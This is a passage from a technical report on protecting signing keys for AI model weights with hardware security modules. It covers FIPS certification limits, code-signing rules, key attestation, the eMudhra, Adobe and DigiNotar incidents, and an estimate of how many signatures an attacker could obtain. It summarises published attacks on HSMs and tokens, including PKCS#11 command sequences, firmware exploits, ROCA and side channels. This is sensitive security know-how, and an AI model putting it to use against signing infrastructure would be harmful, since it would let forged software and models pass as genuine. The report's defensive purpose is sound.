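| 2 | Login by role, such as "user" or "administrator", and evidence of tampering |
| 3 | Login by individual identity, and detection of and response to tampering |
| 4 | Multi-factor login, and protection against environmental attacks as well as physical intrusion |

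A product can reach Level 1 without dedicated hardware. NIST lists the Go Cryptographic Module, a software library for Go programs, as an active Level 1 module and marks its physical security as "N/A". A signing product can therefore be "FIPS-validated" without keeping keys away from the host. The certificate also gives no assurance about keys loaded from outside, which is another reason to generate a signing key inside the module that will hold it.

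Most of the differences between Levels 2 and 4 concern physical attacks and logins. For a developer worried about an attacker with root access, moving from software to separate hardware matters far more than moving up a level. Level 4 makes more sense for a module kept in a building that the module's owner does not control.

A certificate also covers less of the device than a buyer might expect. Ryan Hurst, an adviser to the firmware-security company Binarly, compiled the public FIPS 140-3 records into a dataset. In *The Certification Ends Where the Code Begins* (Unmitigated Risk, July 2026), he found that validated modules often depend on startup programs, operating systems and update tools that the certificate does not cover.

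Hurst's main example is U-Boot, a widely used program that starts a device. Several modules in his dataset include a version of it, and in some it helps check the firmware's signature before the firmware runs. Binarly's researchers had recently found flaws in the U-Boot code that reads firmware files and checks their signatures. The records may give a version label for a manufacturer's modified copy of U-Boot, but they don't show whether that copy has the flaws or the fixes. HSM makers rarely publish their firmware, so customers can't easily check.

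Hurst does not show that any particular HSM is vulnerable, and his connection with Binarly gives him a stake in the subject. But his point about the limits of the record does not depend on the Binarly research. He recommends treating a certificate as a starting point for questions to the manufacturer, such as whether anyone has analysed the firmware it actually ships.

In a later essay, *Why FIPS 140 Means Running Old Code* (Unmitigated Risk), Hurst reports that 324 of the 415 validated modules he examined (78 per cent) had no recorded public update after their first validation. A reader, Peter Hesse, replied that the rules discourage fixes because a manufacturer that changes the code may have to pay for a new validation and wait a year or more. Hurst worries that AI is making it easier to find errors in old code while validated firmware stays the same. He still thinks HSMs are worth having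 because they separate keys from the host and force owners to decide who may use them.

Hurst does not say how many of the 415 modules were HSMs, and a manufacturer may have fixed a fault without updating the public record. *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026), an unsigned article from 808bits, points out that certificates apply to an exact firmware version in an exact configuration. A customer who installs a fix may therefore be running a version that the certificate does not cover. The article also reports a sales engineer's claim that more than 90 per cent of customers who buy FIPS-enabled HSMs turn FIPS mode off. The claim is second-hand and impossible to check, but owners can easily look up the setting on their own devices.

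Many older HSMs have certificates under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2. Ivezic (2026) reports in *FIPS 140-2 Sunset* that these certificates moved to NIST's "Historical" list on 21 September 2026. US federal agencies may keep using the modules in existing systems but may not put them into new ones. The change did not weaken any device. According to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort*, the new standard makes few major technical changes and takes its requirements from an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790.

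For a developer buying an HSM now, the change mainly means fewer modules to choose from. NIST warned that the selection of FIPS 140-3 modules might be limited for several years. Some small devices have moved to the new standard, including the YubiHSM 2 FIPS, which its maker says passed validation in June 2026 (Yubico, 2026). Support for post-quantum algorithms is even rarer. In *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*, Hurst (2026) found it in 23 of 854 FIPS 140-3 records, six of them for HSMs.

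### The hardware rule for code signing

Ordinary software publishers often must keep their signing keys in hardware. The CA/Browser Forum, an industry group of certificate authorities and software companies, sets the rules for publicly trusted code-signing certificates, which let operating systems identify a program's publisher. Since 1 June 2023, the rules have required publishers to keep their keys in hardware certified to at least FIPS 140-2 Level 2 or to Common Criteria EAL 4+, a level in an international certification scheme. The current version of the rules is the *Code Signing Baseline Requirements* (2026).

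Stricter "extended validation" certificates already required hardware, but publishers with ordinary certificates could generate their keys in software. Morton (2022) explains in *CA/Browser Forum Updates Requirements for Code Signing Certificate Private Keys* that this made the private key easy to distribute, which increased the risk of compromise. The earlier rules for ordinary certificates also accepted an uncertified USB token or SD card if the publisher kept it apart from the signing machine until a signing session began.

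Publishers can now use their own device, a cloud service or a specialist signing service. A cloud customer must keep the key inside the provider's certified hardware and log all access, operations and configuration changes. A signing service must use Level 3 hardware, or the Common Criteria equivalent, and require either multi-factor or server-to-server authentication before it signs. With server-to-server authentication, an attacker who has root access to the publisher's server can use that server's credentials to request signatures.

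The minimum requirement for publishers still refers to FIPS 140-2, without specifying whether a validation certificate on the Historical list is enough. A developer who plans to rely on an older device should ask the certificate authority before buying a code-signing certificate.

The rule requires a developer who signs AI models with a code-signing certificate to keep the key in hardware. The Forum defines "code" as any continuous set of bits that someone has signed, or could sign, with the key for such a certificate, so a file of weights qualifies. The rule does not apply to a company that runs its own certificate authority for internal purposes only.

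OMS does not add a hardware requirement of its own, so two models can have equally valid OMS signatures even if one developer kept the key in a certified HSM and the other left it on a laptop. The certificate chain for IBM's newer Granite models ends at a DigiCert root, but this alone does not show that the code-signing rule covers IBM's key.

### How a verifier can tell where a key is

Users cannot tell from a signature whether the private key is stored in SoftHSM or in an HSM. ECDSA verification uses the hash, the two numbers in the signature and the public key, none of which depends on where the private key is stored, so signatures made with the same key in either one pass the same check. Users cannot tell from the PKCS#11 attributes either, since these can be the same in both.

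Key attestation fills this gap with a second signature from the device itself. The details vary by manufacturer, but the process usually works as follows.

1. The manufacturer gives each module an identity key, whose private half stays inside, and signs a certificate for it.
2. The developer generates a model-signing key in the module and requests an attestation.
3. The module produces a statement that contains the new public key and records that the private key was generated inside and cannot leave. It signs this statement with its identity key.
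4. A verifier checks the identity certificate against the manufacturer's root certificate, and then the signature on the statement.
5. The verifier compares the public key in the statement with the one that checks the model's signature. They must match, or the attestation is about some other key.

SoftHSM can generate a key pair and sign a similar statement, but it has no identity key certified by an HSM manufacturer, so the fourth step fails.

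Smith describes a comparable mechanism in an earlier module, the IBM 4758, where a chain of certificates tied a private key to the software running inside the module. Support for remote attestation is still uneven. Aumasson and Majeri warned in 2024 that an HSM may lack it, so a developer who wants it has reason to check before buying.

In code signing, the certificate authority usually checks that a publisher's key is in suitable hardware. Attestation is one of seven methods it can use. Sectigo, a large certificate authority, runs a service that checks attestations from compatible HSMs, according to SignMyCode's *CA/B Forum Baseline Requirements v2.8 for Code Signing Certificates*. Other methods include shipping the publisher a device that already holds the key, having an approved auditor watch the key's creation, and accepting a report on a cloud account's settings.

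An authority may accept an IT audit that the publisher carried out internally, but this is weaker evidence than a signed statement from the device because it depends on the publisher's honesty and competence. The rules do not require the certificate to show which method the authority used, so a user who sees a valid code-signing certificate knows only that the authority should have checked somehow.

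A model developer could give users better evidence by publishing the attestation alongside her certificate. To check it, users would need the manufacturer's root certificate and a tool that can parse the attestation's format, which is a lot to expect when few people seem to check model signatures at all. A company that buys models under contract could more realistically check the attestation once, when it first decides to trust the developer's public key.

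Even then, the company has to trust the manufacturer to protect its root key and write firmware that reports accurately. Smith raises the harder problem that if an earlier version of the code that loads a module's firmware was malicious, it may be impossible to trust what the module reports about its present state. Attestation also covers only the key's location, not the requests to use it. If the HSM were connected to a compromised host, the attestation would still be valid, and so would every signature the attacker obtained from the HSM.

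## How have keys in certified hardware been exposed or weakened?

Since the early 1990s, researchers have found ways to extract keys from security hardware, often without opening it. Some faults were in the commands that devices accepted, others in their firmware or in the way they generated keys. In the costliest recent case, a script written by the owner's staff caused the damage, although the hardware worked properly.

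### Permitted commands that revealed keys

An HSM accepts dozens of commands, and a command that is harmless alone may be dangerous when it follows another. According to Focardi and Luccio, Longley and Rigby found the first flaw of this kind in the early 1990s, in a device that turned out to be an Eracom HSM used in the cash-machine network.

Clulow (2003), in *On the Security of PKCS #11*, was the first to publish such flaws in the standard interface. He considered a dishonest security officer, a dishonest user, and an outsider who obtains a password or a logged-in session. An attacker with root access to a signing host is in the outsider's position. The designers of PKCS #11 had accepted that an outsider might steal a PIN or insert commands, but claimed that keys marked "sensitive" would stay safe even then. Clulow showed that an attacker could combine permitted commands to reveal such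 keys.

Several of his results required an extractable key, so they did not contradict the designers' claim about non-extractable keys. Two others did contradict it, but they involved secret keys for DES, an old encryption method, and needed a lot of computation. Neither applies directly to a private signing key that its owner made non-extractable from the start.

*Formal Analysis of PKCS#11* (Delaune, Kremer and Steel, 2008) then described the interface mathematically, which allowed a computer to search for dangerous sequences of commands. A later tool, Tookan, built on this model and tested the sequences it found on real devices. Focardi and three colleagues used Tookan to test 17 commercial tokens in *Attacking and Fixing PKCS#11 Security Tokens* (2010). Nine were vulnerable, and the other eight offered only severely restricted functions. By February 2011 the team had tested one more device,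 and Steel (2011), under the same title, reported that 10 out of 18 were vulnerable.

Many of these devices failed in a simpler way than Clulow's work suggests. In results published by the Venice research group secgroup, the first fault Tookan found in six of the ten vulnerable devices was that they released "sensitive" keys in readable form. One of the six was the SecurID 800 from RSA, the company that wrote the standard. The group also found that every device that let applications wrap sensitive keys was open to some attack. Two software tokens, IBM's openCryptoki and a simulator of an Eracom HSM, also had flaws.

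The team tested USB tokens and smart cards rather than large HSMs, and it gave manufacturers at least five months' notice before publishing. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how many devices on sale today are vulnerable, but they show that a "sensitive" or "non-extractable" setting protects a key only as well as the firmware enforces it.

### Configurations with a proof

As a partial remedy, PKCS#11 has since 2004 let the owner mark a key so that the device will wrap it only under another key that the security officer has declared trusted. Focardi and Luccio complain that this setting is optional and that the standard does not explain how to manage the trusted keys. The 2014 usage guide still said that a stolen PIN or a rogue program could not compromise sensitive keys. Researchers had proposed a safer wrapping method to OASIS, without success.

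Leaving the setting off lets anyone who reaches the interface obtain an extractable key, such as a signing key that a developer wants to be able to back up or move to another module. Focardi and Luccio say this completely defeats the purpose of an HSM, which is fair for extractable keys. They overstate the risk when they say any key could be obtained, because a correctly working device will not wrap a non-extractable one.

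Two later studies proved that particular configurations are secure. In one of them, *A Provably Secure PKCS#11 Configuration Without Authenticated Attributes*, Stanley-Oakes (2018) required that an attacker who can send any permitted command and who obtains some of the keys be no better off than someone attacking the underlying encryption and signature methods directly. A configuration that the Tookan team proposed in 2010 did not meet this requirement. Stanley-Oakes tightened its rules and proved the revised configuration secure, including a version that supports digital signatures. The proof assumes that nobody can change a key's attributes after its creation and that the device does not use public keys for wrapping.

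He also examined Caml Crush, a program that sits between applications and a token and rejects risky commands. Both of its rule sets had faults. One relied on a secret stored in plaintext in the program's configuration file. The other allowed a key to have two different uses, which is safe only if the two methods are safe in combination. Such a filter also has to run on a separate machine, because an attacker with root access to the host could otherwise remove it.

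Focardi and Luccio instead left the whole interface open to applications and restricted the people who manage keys by giving them separate logins, which they demonstrated on AWS CloudHSM. They used Tamarin, an automated proof tool, to verify that an attacker in full control of the application can't obtain the protected keys. The proof holds as long as the attacker doesn't have the security officer's or a key manager's login, and both of them follow the rules.

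A developer can get much of this protection from a non-extractable key and a signing login that cannot manage keys. But both proofs assume that the device follows its rules.

### A module taken over from its host

In 2019 Gabriel Campana and Jean-Baptiste Bédrune, from the security team at the cryptocurrency hardware wallet maker Ledger, tested an HSM in the form of a plug-in card. They assumed that an attacker had already compromised the host and could send commands to the card, but had no login for it. Most attackers with root access are in a stronger position, because they can usually get the signing program's PIN as well.

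Ledger's *Everybody be Cool, This is a Robbery!* (2019) reports 14 vulnerabilities in a hardware security module. Most or all were memory errors, and at least one let an attacker without a login run their own code inside the module. The researchers could then copy every secret it held, including keys that the interface would have refused to release.

They could also bypass the firmware signature check and install altered firmware that survived later updates. Their version changed the random number generator so that the module's keys became predictable. If an owner found the intrusion, cleaned the host and generated a new signing key in the same module, the attacker could still work out that key.

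Ledger did not name the manufacturer, but Gemalto confirmed that the affected model was its SafeNet ProtectServer PSI-E2/PSE2, according to *A Hardware Security Module is found not immune to hacking* (2019), a memo from CERT-EU, the computer emergency team of the EU institutions. The module had a FIPS 140-2 Level 3 certificate, one level above the minimum that the code-signing rules now set for publishers. CERT-EU concluded that certification does not guarantee that an HSM is secure.

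Gemalto fixed the flaws in new firmware. The update protects a module that nobody has attacked, but it does not remove a firmware backdoor that an attacker has already installed. CERT-EU thought it plausible that some modules in critical infrastructure contained such backdoors, though neither CERT-EU nor Ledger reported an attack outside the laboratory.

This is one study of one model, a card that ran a version of the Linux kernel released in 2009. Ledger warns that security may differ considerably between manufacturers and even between one manufacturer's products. It also explains that few independent researchers examine HSMs because they are expensive and their owners keep them in locked rooms. The shortage of published flaws in other HSMs is therefore weak evidence that they have none.

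The researchers used the maker's development kit to study the card from the inside, but according to CERT-EU, an attacker would not need the kit to exploit what they found. A developer who learns that an intruder has had root access to her signing host should find out early which firmware version the module was running at the time. If that version had a known flaw that an attacker could reach from the host, she should treat the key as stolen and replace both the key and the module. An attestation from the same module would not be enough to show that the key is safe.

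### Weak keys and leaking chips

If a device generates guessable keys, an attacker can recover them without access to the device or its host. In October 2017, Nemec, Sys and colleagues disclosed such a fault, known as ROCA, in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*. The German manufacturer Infineon supplied a software library for its security chips that generated keys for RSA, the other widely used signature method besides ECDSA. These keys were much less random than their length suggested, so anyone with the public key could compute the private key.

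The work depended on the length of the key. For a 2048-bit key, then the usual length, the researchers estimated at most 100 years on a single processor core, and half that on average. An attacker could divide the work among thousands of rented machines, so a well-funded group could afford it. The chips were in smart cards, TPMs and USB tokens, and some products were certified under FIPS 140-2 and Common Criteria EAL 5+. Estonia had issued about 750,000 identity cards with these chips, and in November 2017 it suspended the cards' certificates until their holders updated them.

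ROCA is an exception to the advice to generate a signing key inside the device that will hold it, because keys generated elsewhere and imported were not affected. The advice still makes sense, but it depends on the quality of the chip's key generator. The researchers also published a quick test that recognises a ROCA key from its public half. Owners had to update or replace the device and then generate new keys, since an update alone could not repair a weak key.

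A flaw in the signature algorithm would also let attackers work from public information, but it would affect keys in software just as much. In *Are Your Hardware Keys Still Safe?*, Petersson (2026) considers that possibility for USB keys, TPMs and HSMs.

In September 2024, Thomas Roche of the French company NinjaLab published *EUCLEAK*, which described another flaw in Infineon's library. The flaw created a side channel, a physical effect that leaks information about the key. In this case, it was the chip's electromagnetic emissions while it computed ECDSA signatures. Roche recovered a private key from a YubiKey 5, a popular USB security key. He said the flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest levels.

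To exploit the flaw in Infineon's library, an attacker needs physical possession of the device, not just root access to the host. The attacker must open the device and measure the chip with equipment that cost Roche about €11,000, and may also need the PIN. The measurements take only minutes, but the attacker must then return the device in a condition that won't make its owner suspicious. Yubico replaced Infineon's library with its own in YubiKey firmware 5.7, released in May 2024. The YubiHSM 2, the company's small HSM, was vulnerable before version 2.4.0. Neither product accepts firmware updates, so owners of older devices can only guard them closely or buy new ones.

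A TPM normally locks itself after several wrong PINs, which makes even a short PIN hard to guess. The Hacker News' *New Attack Bypasses TPM Lockout to Crack Windows Hello and BitLocker PINs* (2026) reports that researchers with physical access bypassed this limit on AMD and some Intel computers, and could find PINs in days instead of years. For a model developer, this is mainly a reason to use a long PIN if the signing machine is a laptop or is kept in a shared office.

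### eMudhra's key ceremony

An instructive recent failure required no flaw in the hardware. eMudhra is an Indian certificate authority whose certificates the major browsers and operating systems accepted. On 30 April 2025, it generated 16 keys in Utimaco HSMs at a key ceremony, a formal procedure for creating important keys. Each key belonged to an intermediate authority, which signs customers' certificates and derives its authority from a root.

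Some customers required eMudhra to keep its keys in the United States or Europe, so the company planned to move the new keys to HSMs at its sites there. Those HSMs came from a different manufacturer, Crypto4A. Modules from different makers offer only limited ways to exchange keys, so eMudhra's staff wrote a Python script to wrap each key for transport and then unwrap it. They rehearsed the transfer during the ceremony and switched off the Utimaco module's FIPS-approved mode for the rehearsal, as an approved exception.

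Once the script had wrapped and unwrapped a key, it also read the private half into the memory of the computer that staff were using for the ceremony, and then made a new key from what it had read. According to The Hacker News' *eMudhra Revokes 8 More CAs It Previously Declared Unaffected by Key Compromise* (2026), which draws on the company's incident report, eight of the keys were for ECDSA, and one faulty line in the script kept only the first byte of each.

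These keys should have been random 384-bit numbers, but each fit in a single byte. A byte has only 255 nonzero values, so anyone who suspected the fault could find the private key at once. The Hacker News worked out all eight private keys from eMudhra's public certificates, and they ranged from 4 to 237.

The strong keys still existed, but each rebuilt key had almost the same label as its original, and staff mistakenly sent the weak ones for certification. eMudhra signed them with its own root, and Sectigo, another authority, received them for cross-signing, which extends trust to a certificate from a second root.

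#### Eighteen months without detection

The weak keys produced valid signatures, as any ECDSA key does. Automated checks of the certificates' format found nothing wrong, and neither did two annual audits under WebTrust, the audit scheme for certificate authorities. Nobody at the ceremony tested the strength of the keys or compared the certified public keys with those the HSM had first generated. Comparing them would have required only a record of 16 public keys and no special knowledge.

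An early warning came in June 2025, when Mozilla's monitoring service found invalid signatures on six of eMudhra's revocation lists, which identify the certificates that verifiers should reject. The company had signed the lists with the wrong private key (Mozilla Bugzilla, 2025). It fixed the signatures by signing the lists again with the weak keys, which matched its certificates. The error showed that two keys existed where there should have been one, but eMudhra treated it as a mistake about which key to use.

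The certificates had been public for about 18 months when the problem became known in October 2026, according to iTnews' *eMudhra fiasco widens*. eMudhra revoked the eight authorities on 18 October. Greig (2026), in *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident*, reports that the keys would have let attackers issue certificates for websites they did not control, and that Firefox, Apple and Chrome blocked them.

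*CERT-In warns of security risk in eight eMudhra digital certificates* (Kumar, 2026) reports, citing an advisory by India's cybersecurity agency, that six of the eight authorities issued website certificates and two issued code-signing certificates. The two code-signing authorities matter most for AI models. With either one's key, an attacker could have made a certificate in any software publisher's name and signed with it. The publisher's own HSM would not have prevented this, because the attacker would not have used the publisher's key.

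eMudhra found no evidence of misuse, according to Free Press Journal's *eMudhra Apologises After Weak Keys Expose Eight Certificate Authorities* (2026). This is only mildly reassuring, because the company's logs would not show a key being used elsewhere.

#### Two accounts of the same day

eMudhra's explanation changed considerably between October and November. Hochstein (2026), in *Quick thoughts about the eMudhra incident*, quotes the company's first comments on Mozilla's bug tracker. OpenNET's *Проблемные корневые сертификаты eMudhra были сгенерированы в HSM и прошли независимый аудит* (2026), a Russian-language news report, summarises its public statement of the same week.

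| Point | October 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the weak keys | A flaw in the script led to a second, weaker set of keys "onboard" the HSM | The script read the keys out of the HSM and rebuilt them from shortened copies |
| Did private keys leave the HSM in readable form? | No, the HSM creates and stores them and they never leave it unencrypted | Yes, the script put them in the ceremony computer's memory |
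| The eight RSA keys | Took "a different path" and were unaffected | Went through the same step, though the script did not shorten them |

The script had exposed every key in the HSM, but in its first public statement the company said nobody had noticed the fault because the keys inside the HSM were secret. The company warned in October that its assessment was preliminary, and said in November that its earlier answers had reflected only what its teams had gathered by then, which may be true. Staff who trust a module's guarantee may not think to check whether their own procedure has bypassed it.

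The RSA keys are harder to judge. They were full strength, and nobody has shown that anyone copied them, but the components of each private key had been in the memory of an ordinary Python program, much as a key in SoftHSM would be. The logs and files from the ceremony computer were not enough to establish reliably what happened to those components afterwards. eMudhra admitted it could not show that it had followed its own rule for moving keys in and out of an HSM, and in early November it revoked the eight RSA authorities too. Its list of affected certificates has 195 entries, two of them for code signing.

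The company gave "cessation of operation" rather than key compromise as the reason for this second revocation, and participants in the discussion asked why. The stated reason matters because users rely on it to decide whether to suspect what the key signed in the past.

On 22 October, eMudhra (2026) announced that it was leaving the global website certificate business. iTnews reports that Microsoft withdrew its trust in the company, and Mozilla Bugzilla's *eMudhra* (2026) links to the removal of one of eMudhra's root certificates from Mozilla's software. The same record lists complaints that two Indian government websites would no longer load.

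eMudhra says that the HSMs worked correctly throughout and blames its script and controls. Hochstein, who writes about software failures, notes that customers had asked for local storage to improve security, and that the fault arose during a test. His wider point is that any new requirement, even one meant to improve security, adds complexity and with it new risks. A model developer who has to move a signing key between two makers' modules might do better to generate a separate key in each and publish both public keys. Should she need to move one after all, she can rehearse with a throwaway key and destroy it before the real ceremony.

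### Which failures are open to root access

These failures call for different defences, because control of the signing host helps an attacker in only some of them.

| Failure | What an attacker needs | Is root access to the signing host enough? |
|---|---|---|
| PKCS#11 interface flaws | A login, and a flawed token or loose settings | Yes, under those conditions |
| Ledger's firmware flaws | The ability to send commands to an unpatched module | Yes, without a login |
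| ROCA | The public key and a lot of computing power | Not needed |
| Infineon's side channel | The device itself and laboratory equipment | No |
| TPM lockout bypass | The computer itself | No |
| eMudhra's ECDSA keys | A public certificate, after the operator's mistake | Not needed |
| eMudhra's RSA keys | Access to the ceremony computer's memory, after the operator's mistake | Only if the same computer does both jobs |

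When an attacker has root access, firmware flaws are the most serious of these, because the owner can configure everything correctly and still lose the key. They are also the hardest to assess from outside. Interface flaws are easier to guard against, since a developer can create a throwaway key with the same settings as the signing key and test whether the device refuses to release or wrap it. The two physical attacks matter mainly for small devices that people carry around or keep in drawers, and much less for a module in a guarded data centre.

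Cleaning or disconnecting the host would not have helped with ROCA or eMudhra's weak keys, so in that respect they were worse than a compromised host. Checking the public key before anyone trusts it would have caught eMudhra's error, and would catch a ROCA key now that a test exists.

Hardware is still a reasonable choice, since an attacker with root access can take a key from SoftHSM without any such fault or mistake. A developer who finds an intruder on her signing host has good reason to think the intruder did not extract the key from the HSM if its firmware was up to date, the key was non-extractable from the start, and no script ever handled the key. But signatures the HSM made during the intrusion may not be trustworthy.

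## What can an attacker do with a key that never leaves the hardware?

Because an HSM receives only a hash, it signs a sabotaged model the same way it signs a genuine one. An attacker who controls the host and has its login to the HSM can therefore get any signature the developer could. HSMs mainly address theft of the signing key, which a NIST (2018) bulletin on code signing lists as a separate threat from the signing of malicious code.

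According to Unmitigated Risk's *HSMs Largely Protect Keys from Theft Rather Than Abuse*, programs often log in to an HSM with passwords or access codes that an automated system has copied onto the machine. These stay in ordinary files, and owners seldom change them, so a stolen login may keep working long after the attacker has left the host.

Intruders misused keys held in HSMs at DigiNotar in 2011 and at Adobe in 2012. The Adobe case is the simpler of the two.

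### Adobe's build server

On the evening of 12 September 2012, an unnamed party sent Adobe two malicious programs with valid Adobe signatures, as Zetter reported in *Hackers Breached Adobe Server in Order to Sign Their Malware* (2012). One, pwdump7, extracts password hashes from Windows, and the other, myGeeksmail.dll, is an add-on for web servers. According to Adobe's *Security Advisory* (2012), the attackers had the add-on signed on the evening of 25 July and the two files that made up pwdump7 a day later, 27 seconds apart. Adobe found no other malicious files, so the known misuse amounts to three signatures.

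Anyone could already download pwdump7, so it is not obvious why the attackers wanted it signed. A reader commenting on Esler (2012), *Adobe certification revocation for October 4th*, suggested that they were targeting a server that runs only programs from trusted publishers. A company that loads only signed AI models relies on the same kind of rule.

Esler quotes Adobe's account of the break-in. The attackers first got into another Adobe machine and from there reached a build server, a computer that turns source code into finished programs. The server's only right in the signing system was to request signatures, but that was enough for the attackers. They submitted their files through the same protocol used for genuine Adobe software, and the signing service signed them.

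The server's configuration did not meet Adobe's standards, and the company had missed this when it gave the server access to the signing service. The server's account could read the source code of only one product, but the signing service evidently did not restrict signing to that product, since it signed two programs that were not Adobe's.

Adobe confirmed that the private key had not left its HSM. In SecurityWeek's *Adobe Revoking Code Signing Certificate Used To Sign Malware*, a spokeswoman answered "Definitely not!" when asked whether anyone had stolen the certificates.

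Adobe shut down its signing system as soon as it had verified the signatures, according to its announcement, which Walton (2012) copied to a mailing list in *Speaking of Code Signing*. On 4 October it revoked the certificate for everything signed after 10 July, 15 days before the first known fraudulent signature. Dark Reading's *Adobe Says Its Code Signing Infrastructure Has Been Hacked* dates the break-in to early July, so Adobe probably chose the cut-off to cover the whole intrusion.

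Software that Adobe had signed before 10 July remained valid. For the rest, which was Windows software and three programs that ran on both Windows and Macs, the company had to issue updates signed with a new certificate. It signed them through an interim service in which people checked offline that each file was a genuine Adobe product, a check the HSM could not make. It also began work on a permanent replacement for the service.

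Revoking the certificate was still an imperfect remedy. Adobe found that moving it to Windows' untrusted certificate store did not stop the malicious programs from running, and advised administrators to block the programs themselves.

### DigiNotar's certificates

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority that browsers around the world trusted, and the Dutch government used its certificates for public services. The security firm Fox-IT investigated the 2011 break-in, first for DigiNotar and then for the interior ministry. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) reports Fox-IT's findings.

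The intruder entered on 17 June through web servers with outdated software, and by 1 July had reached the part of the network that held the eight servers that issued certificates. Staff needed a hand scan and a PIN to enter the room where these servers and their HSM stood, but those controls did not block access over the network.

The HSM also required an employee to insert a smartcard and type a PIN before a key would work, so an intruder with full control of a server still could not use a key that nobody had activated. But many of DigiNotar's keys were active all the time, because its servers needed an active key to sign new revocation lists automatically. The only keys Fox-IT could clear of suspicion were those for card payments in shops, because their smartcard had reportedly been in a vault for the whole period.

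The intruder first tried to issue certificates on 2 July and succeeded on 10 July. That day one server issued 85 fraudulent certificates, and another issued 198 in four hours. Two more batches of 124 each followed on 18 and 20 July, which brought the known total to 531. The certificates carried names such as Google, Skype, Facebook and the CIA. Hoogstraaten and colleagues do not report that any key left the HSM.

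DigiNotar discovered the fraud on 19 July, when staff repaired a routine test that had stopped working. The test checked the certificates the servers had issued against the company's office records, and the two did not match. DigiNotar revoked the fraudulent certificates it could find and believed by the end of the month that it had contained the problem.

The intruder left the last trace on 24 July, and the main attack began eleven days later. Somebody used a certificate for Google's websites, which DigiNotar had missed, to impersonate Google to internet users. The attack affected about 300,000 internet addresses, and 95 per cent of the requests to check the certificate came from Iran. A Gmail user in Iran raised the alarm on 28 August after Google's Chrome browser, which made an extra check on Google's own certificates, showed him a warning. DigiNotar revoked the certificate the next day.

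Someone calling himself "ComodoHacker" also signed a program with the same certificate, and Windows accepted the signature even though the certificate did not list code signing among its uses.

The Dutch government withdrew its trust in DigiNotar on 3 September, and most browser makers that still trusted the company followed. A court declared it bankrupt on 20 September.

### Is misuse as bad as theft?

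Some people conclude from such cases that it hardly matters whether a key can leave the hardware. A contributor to an online security forum, user1641237, argued that an owner has to permit whatever her own application does with a key, so an attacker with the application's login can do everything useful that the application can and gains little more by copying the key. He was mainly questioning the price of tamper-resistant hardware, and thought a $500 server in a locked metal box would work as well.

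One person who replied to him compared the key to a website's passwords. An attacker who guesses passwords at the login page is slow and conspicuous, and the site can block him, but one who has stolen the file of hashed passwords can work on it on his own computer for as long as he likes. Another person who replied conceded much of the argument. He wrote that a typical network HSM accepts any client with the right certificate and password, both of which must be stored on the client, so the misuse would show up only in the HSM's logs.

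Misuse of a key may be less serious than theft of the key, mainly because misuse ends when the attacker loses access. Once Adobe had shut down its signing system, nobody could get another signature from the key, so the company could leave the certificate valid for three more weeks while customers prepared. If the attackers had copied the key, they could have gone on signing throughout those weeks. But the owner has to end the access, and if the attacker has copied the login, she must change it as well as reinstall the host.

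A second advantage of an HSM is that it can record every request and limit how often the key is used. In practice this has helped less than it should. Adobe learned of the misuse from an outsider, seven weeks after the fraudulent signatures. Unmitigated Risk explains that an HSM has no information about which job a request belongs to, and that customers often let many programs share one section of the device to save work. The log may then show only that somebody used the key, which doesn't distinguish misuse from normal signing.

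An attacker who can use the key but not copy it must also decide what to forge before he is evicted. To get a signature on a model, he needs the finished files, or at least their hashes, while he still has access. Once evicted, he cannot sign an altered copy of a model released later or approve the release of weights produced after he lost access, both of which he could do with a copied key.

None of this helps against an attacker who arrives with his altered model ready and needs one signature.

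### Ten days at ten signatures a second

Suppose an attacker has root access to a signing host for ten days, and its HSM can make ten signatures a second. Nobody has set a limit on its use. He can obtain:

10 days × 86,400 seconds × 10 signatures = 8,640,000 signatures

The rate is realistic, since one contributor to the forum discussion mentions applications that sign millions of transactions a day. An attacker can therefore forge as many signatures as most purposes require. Adobe's attackers are known to have used three signatures, and the most damaging part of the DigiNotar attack needed one.

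The large number of forgeries does make recovery harder. If the developer tried to block each one separately, she would have to send every verifier a list of 8.64 million 32-byte hashes, about 276 megabytes in total. The attacker could also have signed many slightly different copies of the same malicious model, so that blocking one would leave the others valid. She would do better to reject everything signed in those ten days and re-sign the genuine releases.

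Suppose the key's owner limits the HSM to ten signatures a day. An attacker with access to the host for ten days could still obtain 100 signatures, far more than he needs to plant a single model. But the owner could check 100 log entries against her releases in an afternoon. A rate limit therefore does little to prevent fraud, but it makes the cleanup much easier, provided that the attacker cannot change the limit from the host.

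On the eleventh day, the developer removes the attacker and changes the login. If the attacker only misused the key, his total stays at 8.64 million signatures, as long as the signature algorithm is sound. If he copied it, as SoftHSM would have allowed, he can keep signing until every verifier rejects the key. DigiCert notes that public code-signing certificates now last at most 460 days, so a verifier that never receives the revocation might accept his new signatures for another 450 days. OMS also allows bare keys, which have no certificate to expire.

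Ten days of misuse already gives an attacker more signatures than he could want, but extracting the key is still worse because it gives him more time and lets him respond to events.

### A certificate that outlasts the intrusion

If the key in the HSM signs certificates, an attacker can keep signing after he loses access to the HSM. He gets the HSM to sign a certificate for his own key pair, which gives him a private key that verifiers trust. He can decide later what to sign with it. The fraudulent Google certificate worked this way and would have remained valid until July 2013 if nobody had noticed it.

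A fraudulent subordinate certificate is even more dangerous because it makes its holder an intermediate authority. The HSM would sign once and add one entry to its log. The attacker could then certify any number of new keys on his own computer, in any publisher's name, which would give him nearly everything that a copy of the authority's key would.

Hoogstraaten and colleagues found no evidence of a fraudulent subordinate certificate at DigiNotar but could not rule one out. Such a certificate would let its holder issue more certificates. Of the 531 known fraudulent certificates, 187 had names like "Thawte Root CA" and "VeriSign Root CA", which imitated other authorities. The investigators could examine only 333 of the 531, and none of these gave its holder permission to issue certificates. They also warned that some software ignores whether a certificate grants this permission.

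A key that signs only model manifests should not carry this risk. Its certificate should not allow it to issue other certificates, and users' software should enforce that restriction. A developer does face the risk if she runs her own certificate authority, for instance to give each team a signing certificate. She can keep the issuing key in a separate device that no build server can reach and activate it only when she needs it. At DigiNotar, the one smartcard that stayed in a vault protected its keys from an intruder who controlled every server.

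### Cutting off the attacker

What the owner must do to recover depends on what the attacker took away.

| | Misuse of a key in an HSM | Copied key | Fraudulent subordinate certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New forgeries stop when | The owner cuts off the host and changes the login | Every verifier rejects the key | Every verifier rejects the certificate, or the authority that signed it |
| The attacker must choose before eviction | The exact content of each forgery | Nothing | Only the public key in the certificate |
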